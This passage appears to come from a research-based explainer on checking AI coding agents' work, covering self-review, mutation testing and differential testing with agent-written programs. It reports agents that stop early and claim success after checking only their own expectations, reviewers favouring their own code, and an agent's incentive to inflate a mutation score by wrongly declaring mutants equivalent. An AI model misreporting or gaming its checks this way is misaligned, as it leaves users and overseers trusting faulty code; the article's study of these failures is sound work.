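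A later request might also fail because agents write code that is hard to extend. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta first compared requests that started from an agent's own code with the same requests starting from the developers' code, after both had passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged 1 percentage point lower on the agents' code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. This comparison leaves out much bad work, because each model could retry earlier requests until it passed, and each model lost between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects because it never got far enough in them. The comparison still shows that agent-written code that has passed outside tests is nearly as good a base as human code.

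Cuadron and Gupta then let five models continue after a silent miss, as if the submission had been correct. The next request failed its own tests 18 points more often on average than after a correct submission. Part of that increase occurred because the requests after a miss were harder, so for three models they also ran the same requests starting from the developers' correct code.

| Model | Failure rate starting from the developers' code | Failure rate after the agent's own silent miss |
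|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The increase for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two increases are too large for that. These rates count only the new request's tests, so they don't count the old mistake twice. Mistakes also tended to last. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the main experiment, only 27% passed again later.

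These results come from Python projects, many of them small, but a benchmark with four languages shows a similar pattern. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend features in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go projects over 2 to 10 stages. Agents passed the tests for the next stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. Some of that gap is probably because some features are harder, and the benchmark has no comparison starting from correct code, like the one above, to separate out that effect. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error even though they were still in the same conversation, so forgetting between conversations can't be the whole explanation.

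Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found that failing agents on *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark covering nine languages, often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

### Reviewing finished code

Reviewing the finished code may do little to compensate for an agent's weak tests. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 implementations to judge, half of them correct, without saying who had written them. Although the models could write and run tests, they were right 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

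Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three, all GPT models, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The GPT reviewers judged their own code much more favourably, whether it was right or wrong, so a model's approval of its own code is especially weak evidence that the code is correct. Some of the apparent errors may come from the benchmark, since a reviewer can't reliably identify a fault that only an overly strict hidden test would reveal.

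The reviewers' tests did no better. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote tests that failed on the wrong implementation and passed on its correct counterpart in only 13% of pairs. In a separate experiment, four models wrote test suites from the descriptions alone, and between 30% and 56% of those suites passed on the developers' correct code. A single wrong expectation makes a suite fail, so most of the individual tests may still have been right. But an agent that treated every failure as a bug would often have changed correct code.

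### What one message from outside can repair

The shop's owner may notice that the fees look wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this situation with a single message. If hidden tests failed after any of requests 1 to 19, they sent the agent that request's description again and told it that outside verification had failed, but not which tests. The agent then had one chance to repair the code.

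Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 percentage points and GPT-5.6 only 1, and the gains were statistically clear for seven of the ten models. In a related experiment, restarting the agent in a fresh conversation without the message didn't help, so the gain came from learning that something was wrong. After a successful repair in that experiment, the agent failed the next request about as often as it did after work that was correct from the start.

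The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the repair starting in a new conversation, where the agent has to work out again what it had built. The extra rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

More specific information helped more than repetition. With only the bare message, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its failures in one round and 29% in up to four rounds. When it was given the names of the failing tests, it repaired 45% in one round, but it also broke a working test in 12% of those rounds, compared with 7% after the bare message.

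All these messages were based on the hidden tests, which are more consistent than the sources most project owners have. To imitate a less reliable observer, Cuadron and Gupta also sent the message after some submissions that had passed. When they did this for one in ten correct submissions, completion for every model with finished results stayed within the margin of error of its level with accurate messages. When they did it for half the correct submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 lost its entire gain.

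## What does mutation testing show about a suite the agent wrote?

Mutation testing shows whether a passing test suite catches mistakes or checks almost nothing. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small change meant to introduce a fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests still pass on a changed copy, they would also miss the same fault introduced by accident.

Mutation testing is good at finding gaps in a suite, including one that an agent wrote. But it doesn't show whether the program was right to begin with, and the tests for the shop's faulty shipping function still get a perfect score.

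### From mutants to a score

Testers call each changed copy a mutant, and the rules for making the changes mutation operators. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) lists the default operators of Cosmic Ray, a tool for Python. They include swapping arithmetic operators and comparisons, replacing constants and conditions, and deleting statements. The procedure is:

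1. Run the suite on the unchanged program and confirm that it passes.
2. Apply one operator in one place to make a mutant.
3. Run the suite on the mutant. If a test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives.
4. Repeat with other places and operators, then examine the survivors.

A mutant can survive for several reasons, which *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes in terms of how far the fault propagates. The suite may have no test that runs the changed line. A test may run the line, but with an input for which the change makes no difference. Or the change may alter what the program computes, but no assertion checks the affected value. Each case needs a different repair: a test that reaches the line, a better input or a stronger assertion.

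Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original on every input. If the shop's prices are in whole cents, changing "at least 50" to "more than 49.99" has no effect, so no correct test can fail on it. Such mutants are called equivalent, and they don't belong in the score:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, so the denominator of the mutation score depends partly on judgement. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) remove duplicates and mutants that don't compile, but keep equivalent mutants on the grounds that there are usually too few to matter.

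### Do planted faults stand for real ones?

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. Two old hypotheses support this assumption. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so most real faults are small. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple faults will also catch more complex ones.

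The best-known evidence for mutation testing comes from *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), which studied 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also detected more real faults, even after controlling for code coverage. For 73% of the faults, common mutation operators produced mutants that the fault-revealing tests also caught.

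In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues argued that suite size explains much of the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection, because larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults. When they held size constant, the correlations were weak. But suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. So surviving mutants are a good guide to improving a suite, but a score of 90% does not mean that the suite would catch 90% of real faults.

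Language models can now write mutants that look more like real bugs. Wang and colleagues built a system called SMART, which shows a model similar bugs from other projects before the model writes a mutant. They tested it on 1,991 real Java bugs and measured how often the tests that reveal a bug also catch the mutants made for it. The rate was 92.6% for SMART, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier methods. SMART's mutants still resemble the real bugs only loosely, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 1 means that a mutant and the real bug make exactly the same tests fail.

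Misread specifications fit these hypotheses badly. The fault in the shop's code looks small, since only one multiplication is missing. But the usual operators alter existing code, and the agent's function never uses the discount. None of the Cosmic Ray operators listed above would add the missing multiplication.

### A perfect score for a wrong program

The shop's function compares the undiscounted subtotal with 50. Its three tests expect exactly the fees it returns, as the first row below shows. The other rows show five typical mutants.

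| Change to the function | Fee for (60, 20%) | Fee for (50, 0) | Fee for (49, 0) | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 | None |
| "At least" becomes "greater than" | 0 | 5 | 5 | (50, 0) |
| "At least" becomes "less than" | 5 | 5 | 0 | All three |
| 50 becomes 51 | 0 | 5 | 5 | (50, 0) |
| 50 becomes 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (49, 0) |
| Fee of 5 becomes 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | (49, 0) |

At least one test fails on every mutant, so the score is 5/5, or 100%. The score is partly deserved, because the suite tests values on both sides of the 50-euro limit, and moving that limit by a euro would make a test fail. But the code still gives free shipping to customers with discount codes who should pay for it.

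Suppose that a tool, or a model writing mutants, produces the correct program, which compares s(1 − d) with 50. For the 60-euro order, it computes 48 and returns 5. The agent's test expects 0, so it fails, and the tool records a sixth kill. The score stays at 100% because the tool counts the correct program as a fault that the suite caught.

The original score doesn't depend on the wrong test, because (50, 0) and (49, 0) together kill all five mutants. Without the wrong test, however, the correct program would survive as a mutant, and the agent might try to kill it. To do that, the agent needs a test that passes on the present program and fails on the correct one. Wherever the two differ, the present program returns 0 and the correct one returns 5, so the test must expect 0 from a customer who owes 5. In this case the agent can raise its score only by writing a wrong expected value.

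A mutation score therefore measures how sensitive the tests are to changes to the current program, whether or not that program is correct. If the program is correct, the project needs this sensitivity. In the earlier case, where the function handles discounts properly but no test includes one, a mutant that ignores the discount survives, which shows that a discount test is missing. Adding a test for (60, 20%) with an expected fee of 5 kills the mutant.

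### The filter that removes the useful test

Mutation testing has to start from tests that pass, because a test that fails on the unchanged program would probably fail on most mutants too and appear to kill them. Tools therefore discard failing tests, ask a model to repair them, or ignore their failures.

This requirement is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, but, as with generated regression tests, it removes tests that could reveal an existing fault. In the shop example, it would keep the test that expects 0 for (60, 20%) and discard one that expects 5.

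*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this the "Regression Only Trap". It distinguishes hardening tests, which pass now and protect against future changes, from catching tests, which fail because the new code contains a fault. Most research on generating tests has produced hardening tests, because regression oracles supply their expected values without extra work.

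The wording in these tools reflects the same assumption, that the unmutated code is correct. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions for Meta's ACH system, which writes tests from mutants. These instructions describe the unmutated code to the model as the "original correct class". *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) labels a test that fails on the unmutated module a "wrong-oracle" test, and its system removed 19 of these in the first experiment. Both labels are sensible for code that people have reviewed and used for years, but a function that an agent has just written has no such record, and a failing test may be the first sign of a fault in it.

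A tool could keep the failing tests and sort them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes tests that Meta's hardening workflow discards because they fail on a proposed code change. Some of them pass on the version before the change, and the researchers call these "weak catches". Like any regression oracle, such a test relies on an earlier version that behaves correctly, and the shop's function is new, so it has no earlier version. A tool has to get the expected value for a new function from somewhere else, which is part of why Harman and colleagues consider catching tests the harder problem.

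### Giving a model the surviving mutants

When the program is correct, a list of surviving mutants shows a model what its tests still miss. In July 2026, Otterson ran a pre-registered study (the plan was public before the experiment) to measure how much this helps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite for a Python module, and the rule-based tool mutmut found the mutants that survived. A second model call, the critic, received those mutants and wrote tests to kill them. This repeated for up to four rounds, stopping early if two rounds in a row killed nothing new. No model judged the results, because a mutant counted as killed if a test failed on it.

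The main experiment used four modules, with five starting suites for each. Otterson froze every starting suite before the critic saw it, so that luck in the first draft couldn't affect the comparison. This mattered because the same model with the same instructions had killed from 29 to 45 of the 69 mutants in one module. When Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the critic, it killed 78% of the survivors on average (95% interval: 59% to 94%). Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%.

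The 78% may not hold elsewhere, because the study used so few modules and two of them came from Otterson's own projects. It also applies only to mutants. Tests had to pass on the unmutated module, so the study doesn't show whether the critic would have found a fault already in the code.

Otterson also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model as the critic on the same frozen suites. On average, it killed 18 percentage points more of the survivors than Claude did, with an interval from 4 to 35 points. Much of this difference came from a technical failure, so it is not all evidence that a different model sees what the first one missed. In one run, Claude's first reply broke a formatting rule and its second reached a limit of 32,000 output tokens, the units in which models produce text. The system rejected both replies and credited no kills, while the GPT critic killed 39 of 40 survivors from the same starting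 point. That run accounts for 59% of the total difference in kills, and leaving it out reduces the average gap to about 13 points.

The same problem had earlier produced an entirely false result. In the first experiment, the GPT critic appeared to kill 217 mutants that Claude missed, while Claude killed none that GPT missed. The calculated probability of a difference that large by chance was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. But a limit of 16,000 output tokens applied only to Claude, which writes longer replies. The system had cut off several of Claude's replies without reporting it, rejected them as faulty and recorded zero kills for them.

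With a higher limit and a check for cut-off replies, Claude killed as many mutants as GPT in one of the two affected modules. No rerun of the other module was valid, so Otterson dropped it. That left a count of 5 to 0, all from one module, which isn't statistically significant. None of the automatic checks caught the error. A reviewer reading the finished analysis found it by asking why those replies kept failing.

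### From killed mutants to real bugs

Chang and colleagues used a system called AdverTest to test whether writing tests to catch mutants helps detect real faults. One agent writes tests, and another writes mutants designed to evade them. They take turns, and the test writer always goes last. AdverTest's suites detected 66.6% of 200 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from open-source Java projects. HITS, the best earlier method based on a language model, detected 61.4%, and the older search-based tool EvoSuite detected 44.4%.

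Surviving mutants seem to help the test writer more than a list of unexecuted lines does. On a sample of 50 bugs with a weaker model, the full system detected 54%. Detection fell to 34% when the test writer received the list instead of the mutants, and to 26% without any further rounds.

Writing a test to kill a mutant can also expose a real bug, as happened with a Java charting library. One of its methods arranges blocks inside a container of fixed width, and the faulty version crashed when the left block was wider than the container. No tool's initial tests included such a case. The mutant writer then replaced a call that takes the larger of two numbers with one that takes the smaller, and that mutant survived. To kill it, the test writer wrote a test with a container narrower than its left block, and this test also exposed the real bug.

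However, the call that the mutant writer changed was part of the developers' fix. All the tools in this comparison wrote their tests for the corrected version of each program, and the researchers then ran those tests on the buggy version. Chang and colleagues explain that a tool given the buggy version "would simply encode the buggy behavior as expected". They consider this a standard and fair way to compare tools, and add that most bugs don't involve a mutant of the fix.

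But this condition is decisive for an agent testing its own work. The 66.6% measures how well such tests would catch a bug that someone introduces into correct code, but an agent whose code already has a bug has no corrected version to take expected values from.

Between October and December 2024, Foster and colleagues at Meta ran ACH on 10,795 Kotlin classes from the company's products, including WhatsApp and Instagram. Mutants work well on this kind of code because engineers have already reviewed it and put it into service. Given descriptions of past privacy faults, a model planted similar ones in each class. Of the mutants that compiled and passed all the existing tests, a second model call classified 4,660 as real changes in behaviour. The system then wrote 571 tests, each of which passed on the original class and failed on a mutant that no earlier test had caught.

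Nearly half of the tests, 277, ran no new lines of code, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, but judged only 36% of the tests they rated to be relevant to privacy. They tended to accept tests that covered awkward corner cases or substantial new code. Acceptance is weaker evidence than finding a bug, but during review someone who knows the product sees each expected value and could recognise a wrong one.

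### Comparing agents' suites with human ones

Al-Ahmad and colleagues gave ten model configurations 100 Python classes from the benchmark ClassEval and scored the resulting suites with Cosmic Ray. With the researchers' own instructions, the models' average mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%, compared with 88.3% for the benchmark's human-written suites.

The averages cover different classes. A suite received a score only if the mutation run finished, which it did for 82 of the human suites and for 7 to 84 of the models' suites, depending on the model and the instructions. The highest score, 96.2%, belongs to a DeepSeek model but covers only 7 classes, while the lowest, 90.2% for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning, covers 78. If the classes whose suites ran were also easier to test, the DeepSeek score overstates the model's ability. Al-Ahmad and colleagues say that the unequal groups rule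 out any claim that the models did better than people.

The scores also depend on the instructions. With three shorter sets of instructions from earlier research, some average scores fell below the human average. The lowest was 84.3%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers' own instructions asked for tests that fail if anyone changes an operator, a constant or a condition, which nearly describes Cosmic Ray's mutants.

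The study supports using mutation scores over coverage. The median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and instructions, so coverage couldn't distinguish between them. Suites with more assertions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores, so the number of assertions is a poor guide too. But the models were testing classes from a benchmark. If they had written the classes themselves and misread the task, as the shop's agent did, their suites could have scored just as high.

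### The choice of mutants changes the score

A suite has no single mutation score, because the score depends on which faults are planted. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*. They used two benchmarks of short Python problems that come with a few basic tests and a much larger extended set. They gave models the correct solution and the basic tests, and asked for a subtle fault that would pass those tests. They then used the extended tests to check whether the mutants that passed were faulty.

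On HumanEval, 87.8% of the mutants that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote when it could see the tests passed the basic tests and failed an extended one. The figure was 12.2% when the model couldn't see the tests, and 4.4% for mutmut's mutants. On the other benchmark, the figures were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%, in the same order. Weaker models gained less from seeing the tests. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, reached 31.7% on HumanEval.

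One can calculate from the HumanEval counts how the same basic tests would score against each set of mutants. The table leaves out mutants that didn't compile or timed out, and treats every surviving mutant as a real fault.

| Source of the mutants | Mutants | Killed by the basic tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutmut's fixed rules | 1,778 | 1,473 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the tests | 164 | 143 | 87% |
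| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the tests | 157 | 4 | 3% |

The model looked for holes in the tests and found one in almost every suite. That shows the holes exist but not how much of the program they cover, so the 3% doesn't mean that the tests are nearly worthless. Mutants written by a model that has seen the tests are useful for deciding what to test next, but not for grading a suite. They take longer to produce, though not per useful result. With GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, each confirmed fault on HumanEval took 37 seconds, against 54 seconds with mutmut, because so few of mutmut's mutants revealed anything.

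An agent that knows its own tests could also plant only faults that those tests will catch. It might do this unintentionally, because an agent that never thought about discounts while writing the code is unlikely to think of a discount fault while planting mutants. Using fixed rules to generate the mutants avoids this problem, and Otterson chose mutmut partly to keep the planted faults independent of the models in the study.

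Fixed rules produce less realistic faults than a model does. When Chang and colleagues replaced AdverTest's mutant writer with the rule-based tool MAJOR, detection of real bugs fell from 54% to 46%. That is a difference of four bugs in a sample of 50, so it may be partly chance. A project could use fixed rules to calculate the mutation score and a model to find gaps in the tests.

### Excluding survivors from the score

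An agent can also raise its score without writing a test, by declaring surviving mutants equivalent. Suppose a suite kills 16 of 20 mutants, a score of 80%. If the agent declares three of the four survivors equivalent, the score rises to 16/17, or 94%, and if it declares all four equivalent, the score rises to 100%.

Some exclusions are legitimate, and the number depends on where the mutants came from. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. Chang and colleagues report 3.45% for AdverTest's mutants. When Foster and colleagues examined 381 of ACH's mutants by hand, 36% were equivalent, a share that is hard to treat as negligible and leave out of the calculation. In 61% of those equivalent mutants, the model had only inserted a comment marking a bug and had not changed the code.

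Models make mistakes when they judge equivalence. Before any clean-up, ACH's judge set aside 82 of the mutants in the sample as equivalent or uncertain, but 17 of those were real faults. It also missed more than half of the equivalent mutants. After the system removed identical copies and stripped out added comments, 95% of the exclusions were correct. Foster and colleagues attribute this accuracy more to easy cases than to skill at comparing programs.

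When ACH wrongly excludes a mutant, the only loss is one useful test, because engineers see the tests and not a score. But if an agent reports a mutation score as evidence of its own thoroughness, every wrong exclusion inflates that score. The agent therefore has a reason to exclude mutants wrongly, as well as the opportunity, though none of these studies measured how often agents would do so.

A hand check by Kiele and colleagues suggests that an agent that dismisses surviving mutants as equivalent could overlook many real faults. Of 65 mutants that had survived both the basic and the extended tests, only 9 were equivalent and 49 were real faults. The classification of the remaining 7 depended on how one read an ambiguous task description. One person did the labelling. The share of real faults is probably higher than among ordinary survivors, because the model had written these mutants specifically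 to escape tests.

Three of the 9 mutants counted as equivalent only because the task description ruled out the inputs on which they differed from the original, such as negative numbers. Judging equivalence can therefore require interpreting the specification, and an agent will use its own interpretation. If an agent believed that the shop no longer offered discounts, it could judge a mutant that doesn't apply discounts to be equivalent, and so dismiss the only warning that no test covers them.

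Otterson avoided the question by excluding no survivors, so each reported kill rate is a lower bound. An agent could do the same and separately list the survivors it believes are equivalent, with its reasons. In the example above, the reader would see a kill rate of 80% and four mutants to examine, including any the agent had misjudged.

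## Can a second program written by an agent check the first?

The shop's owner could give the specification to a second agent, ask for another shipping function, and run both programs on thousands of orders. If the fees differ on any order, one of the programs is wrong or the specification is unclear. Running several implementations on the same inputs and examining every disagreement is called differential testing. Nobody has to work out the right fees in advance, so the comparison can cover many more orders than a test suite with expected values.

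A second program is good for exposing mistakes that only one agent makes, but comparing the two programs can't reveal a mistake they share. Programs written from the same specification fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, whether people or agents write them.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

Suppose the second agent notices the last clause of the specification and compares the discounted total with 50 euros. For the 60-euro order with 20% off, its program returns a fee of 5 euros, while the first agent's program returns 0. The disagreement doesn't show which fee is right, but it gives someone a reason to reread the specification, which shows that the fee should be 5 euros.

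The tests still have to include an order on which the two programs disagree, which with 20% off means a subtotal from 50 up to 62.50 euros. If a tool applies that discount and picks whole-euro subtotals from 0 to 99 at random, 13 in 100 orders will expose the mistake on average. If the tool never generates a discount, it won't find the mistake.

If the second agent also overlooks the clause, both programs compare the undiscounted subtotal with 50 and agree on every order. Testing more orders would not reveal the mistake, and adding a third agent with the same misreading would only make the result look more convincing.

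Disagreements on invalid inputs, such as the 150% discount, can mislead. But if every input has exactly one right answer, a disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound:

Pr[two programs disagree] ≤ 2 × Pr[a program is wrong].

If programs that a model writes for a task disagree on 10% of inputs, they must be wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. If they never disagree, this lower bound is zero, which doesn't rule out errors they share.

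When an agent writes a second program to check the first, there is no reason to trust one over the other. But an older program that people already trust can serve as the oracle.

### How often two programs fail together

The value of a second program depends on how often it is wrong on the same inputs as the first. Let p be the chance that each program is wrong on a random input. Let X be 1 when the first program is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define Y in the same way for the second. Each has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Their correlation r is their covariance divided by that variance:

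r = (Pr[both wrong] − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Rearranging gives

Pr[both wrong] = p² + r p(1 − p).

Dividing by p gives p + r(1 − p), the share of one program's errors that fall on inputs where the other program is also wrong. The table shows the results for two programs that are each wrong on 10% of inputs.

| Correlation r | Inputs on which both are wrong | Share of one program's errors |
|---|---|---|
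| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the two programs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, comparing their outputs can miss up to 55% of one program's errors. The share may be lower because two wrong programs can give different wrong answers, which the comparison exposes. Different wrong answers are likely when the programs print a long report, but the shipping function returns either 0 or 5, so two wrong fees will nearly always match.

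More accurate programs have fewer errors to find, but comparing them misses about the same proportion of those errors if r doesn't change. For example, if each program is wrong on 1% of inputs and r is still 0.5, both are wrong on about 0.5% of inputs, which is still half of each program's errors.

### Why separately written programs share mistakes

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority's output at run time. Engineers used the idea in systems where failures are dangerous. On the Airbus A310, for example, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Some people also proposed using a second version for testing, by running both versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever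 the two agreed.

All of this relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults everywhere. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

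Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the failure rates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently.

More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and the students forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37, all of which were among the 231. Comparing the two programs' outputs would therefore have revealed the first program's failures on 194 inputs but none of the second program's failures.

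Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification that all the students shared, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment and the common mistakes came from misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect the shared specification, but there are no known published studies that test this.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how such failures can arise without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The chance p that a random program fails on a random input is the average of θ(x). On a given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

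Pr[both wrong] = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x).

Setting this equal to the earlier formula gives

r = variance of θ(x) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation is therefore zero only if every input is equally hard. In the shop example, θ is high for discounted orders between 50 and 62.50 euros, because everyone who misses the clause gets them wrong, and close to zero for orders without a discount.

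Suppose 18% of inputs are difficult, and 55% of programs fail on each of those while none fail on the rest. A single program then fails on about 10% of inputs (p is about 0.1), and r is about 0.5. A majority vote among many programs does worse, failing on nearly all of the 18%, because most programs are wrong on the difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions can increase failures whenever a majority of programmers would get some inputs wrong.

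When some inputs are hard for many programs, voting needs more versions to be reliable, even if most programs handle any given input correctly. In one hypothetical population they considered, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Voting then takes 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while the formula for independent failures gives five. They also doubted that a single correlation figure could capture how difficulty varies from input to input, so r is best treated as a summary.

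A remedy that follows from the model is to use programmers who find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written with different development methods and showed that this diversity lowers the chance that several versions fail together. A project that uses coding agents can easily vary the language model, the agent system and the programming language.

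### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with all three kinds of variety. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification and 15 example inputs with their correct outputs. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed, and only four gave wrong answers.

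The researchers ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program. As with the students, most versions were very good, and 27 never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, where independent failures would have given about 115. That comparison understates the problem, because one bad version that failed on 10,469 inputs raises the expected number considerably. Among the 13 Pascal versions, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, where the expected number was 2.7.

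A second program can repeat the first one's mistakes even if a different agent system writes it in a different language. Among versions that failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 81 of the 146 pairs in different programming languages.

Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same for some triangles but not for flat ones. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

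Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That does not convincingly explain this mistake, because the question of whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. The mistake looks more like the geometry mistakes the students made in 1986.

Another disagreement fits their explanation better. Some conditions compare an angle with a limit, and the specification leaves open whether to measure the angle itself or the rest of the full turn. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the experiment required programs to compare numbers with limited precision, which made the methods give different results in very close cases. Versions from one Gemini model counted as wrong because the reference program used the other method. Clarifying the specification would be the useful response to this disagreement.

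The experiment covers one small program, with one attempt for each combination of agent system, model and language, so another run would give different counts. The problem is also decades old, and the models may have seen discussions of it in training. The results show that different agents can make identical mistakes, but not how often this would happen on an ordinary project.

### How a vote can discard the right answer

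Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three versions, with each group voting on every input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. They conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful even though the failures are correlated.

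Much of that gain comes from outvoting the one very bad version. Just discarding that version would have lowered the average from 387 to 173 across the remaining 47.

The published totals also suggest why voting helps so little after that. Assume that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three loses the vote on all of those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, whatever the third version does. The number of such groups is

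(18 × 17 / 2) × 30 + (18 × 17 × 16 / 6) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

In the experiment, 5,452 groups failed at least once, so this one fault would explain all but 46 of them. A smaller fault shared by two other versions would explain the rest, because any pair of versions belongs to exactly 46 groups. If that pair shares about 10 failures, the average over all groups is 131, which matches the published figure.

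On this reconstruction, a version chosen at random has a 37.5% chance (18/48) of containing the shared fault. A majority vote among three versions has a 31% chance of being wrong because of it, so tripling the number of programs reduces the risk only slightly.

But a tester can use the disagreements that a majority vote discards. Of the 5,406 groups that lost because of the shared fault, 4,590 (85%) contain a version without it. On the 419 inputs, that version will normally give the right answer and be outvoted two to one. A tester who examined every disagreement would have found the fault in those groups. In the shop example, if two agents overlook the last clause and a third applies it, a majority vote gives free shipping to a customer who owes 5 euros, but the one different fee could still help the owner find the mistake.

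Under the same assumption, an owner who compares one of the 18 faulty versions with another version chosen at random has a 17/47 chance, or 36%, of picking one that shares the fault. Otherwise, the two will disagree on about one random input in 2,400. Running 200 inputs would usually miss the difference, but about 7,000 would find it with 95% probability. The main advantage of differential testing is that nobody needs to write expected answers for those 7,000 inputs.

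### Changing the model matters most

The missile program is a single task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three kinds of instructions: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

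On average, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The figure was 71.8% for edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are where programmers usually hope a second opinion will help.

They also measured how much this correlation reduces the benefit of voting. For each group of three or five solutions, they calculated how much more reliable a majority vote would be than an average member if failures were independent, and how much of that improvement the vote achieved. A group counted as reliable on a problem only if its majority answer passed every test.

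| Solutions in the group | Three solutions | Five solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| In the same language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Written under the same instructions | 41% | 42% |
| Written under different instructions | 44% | 44% |

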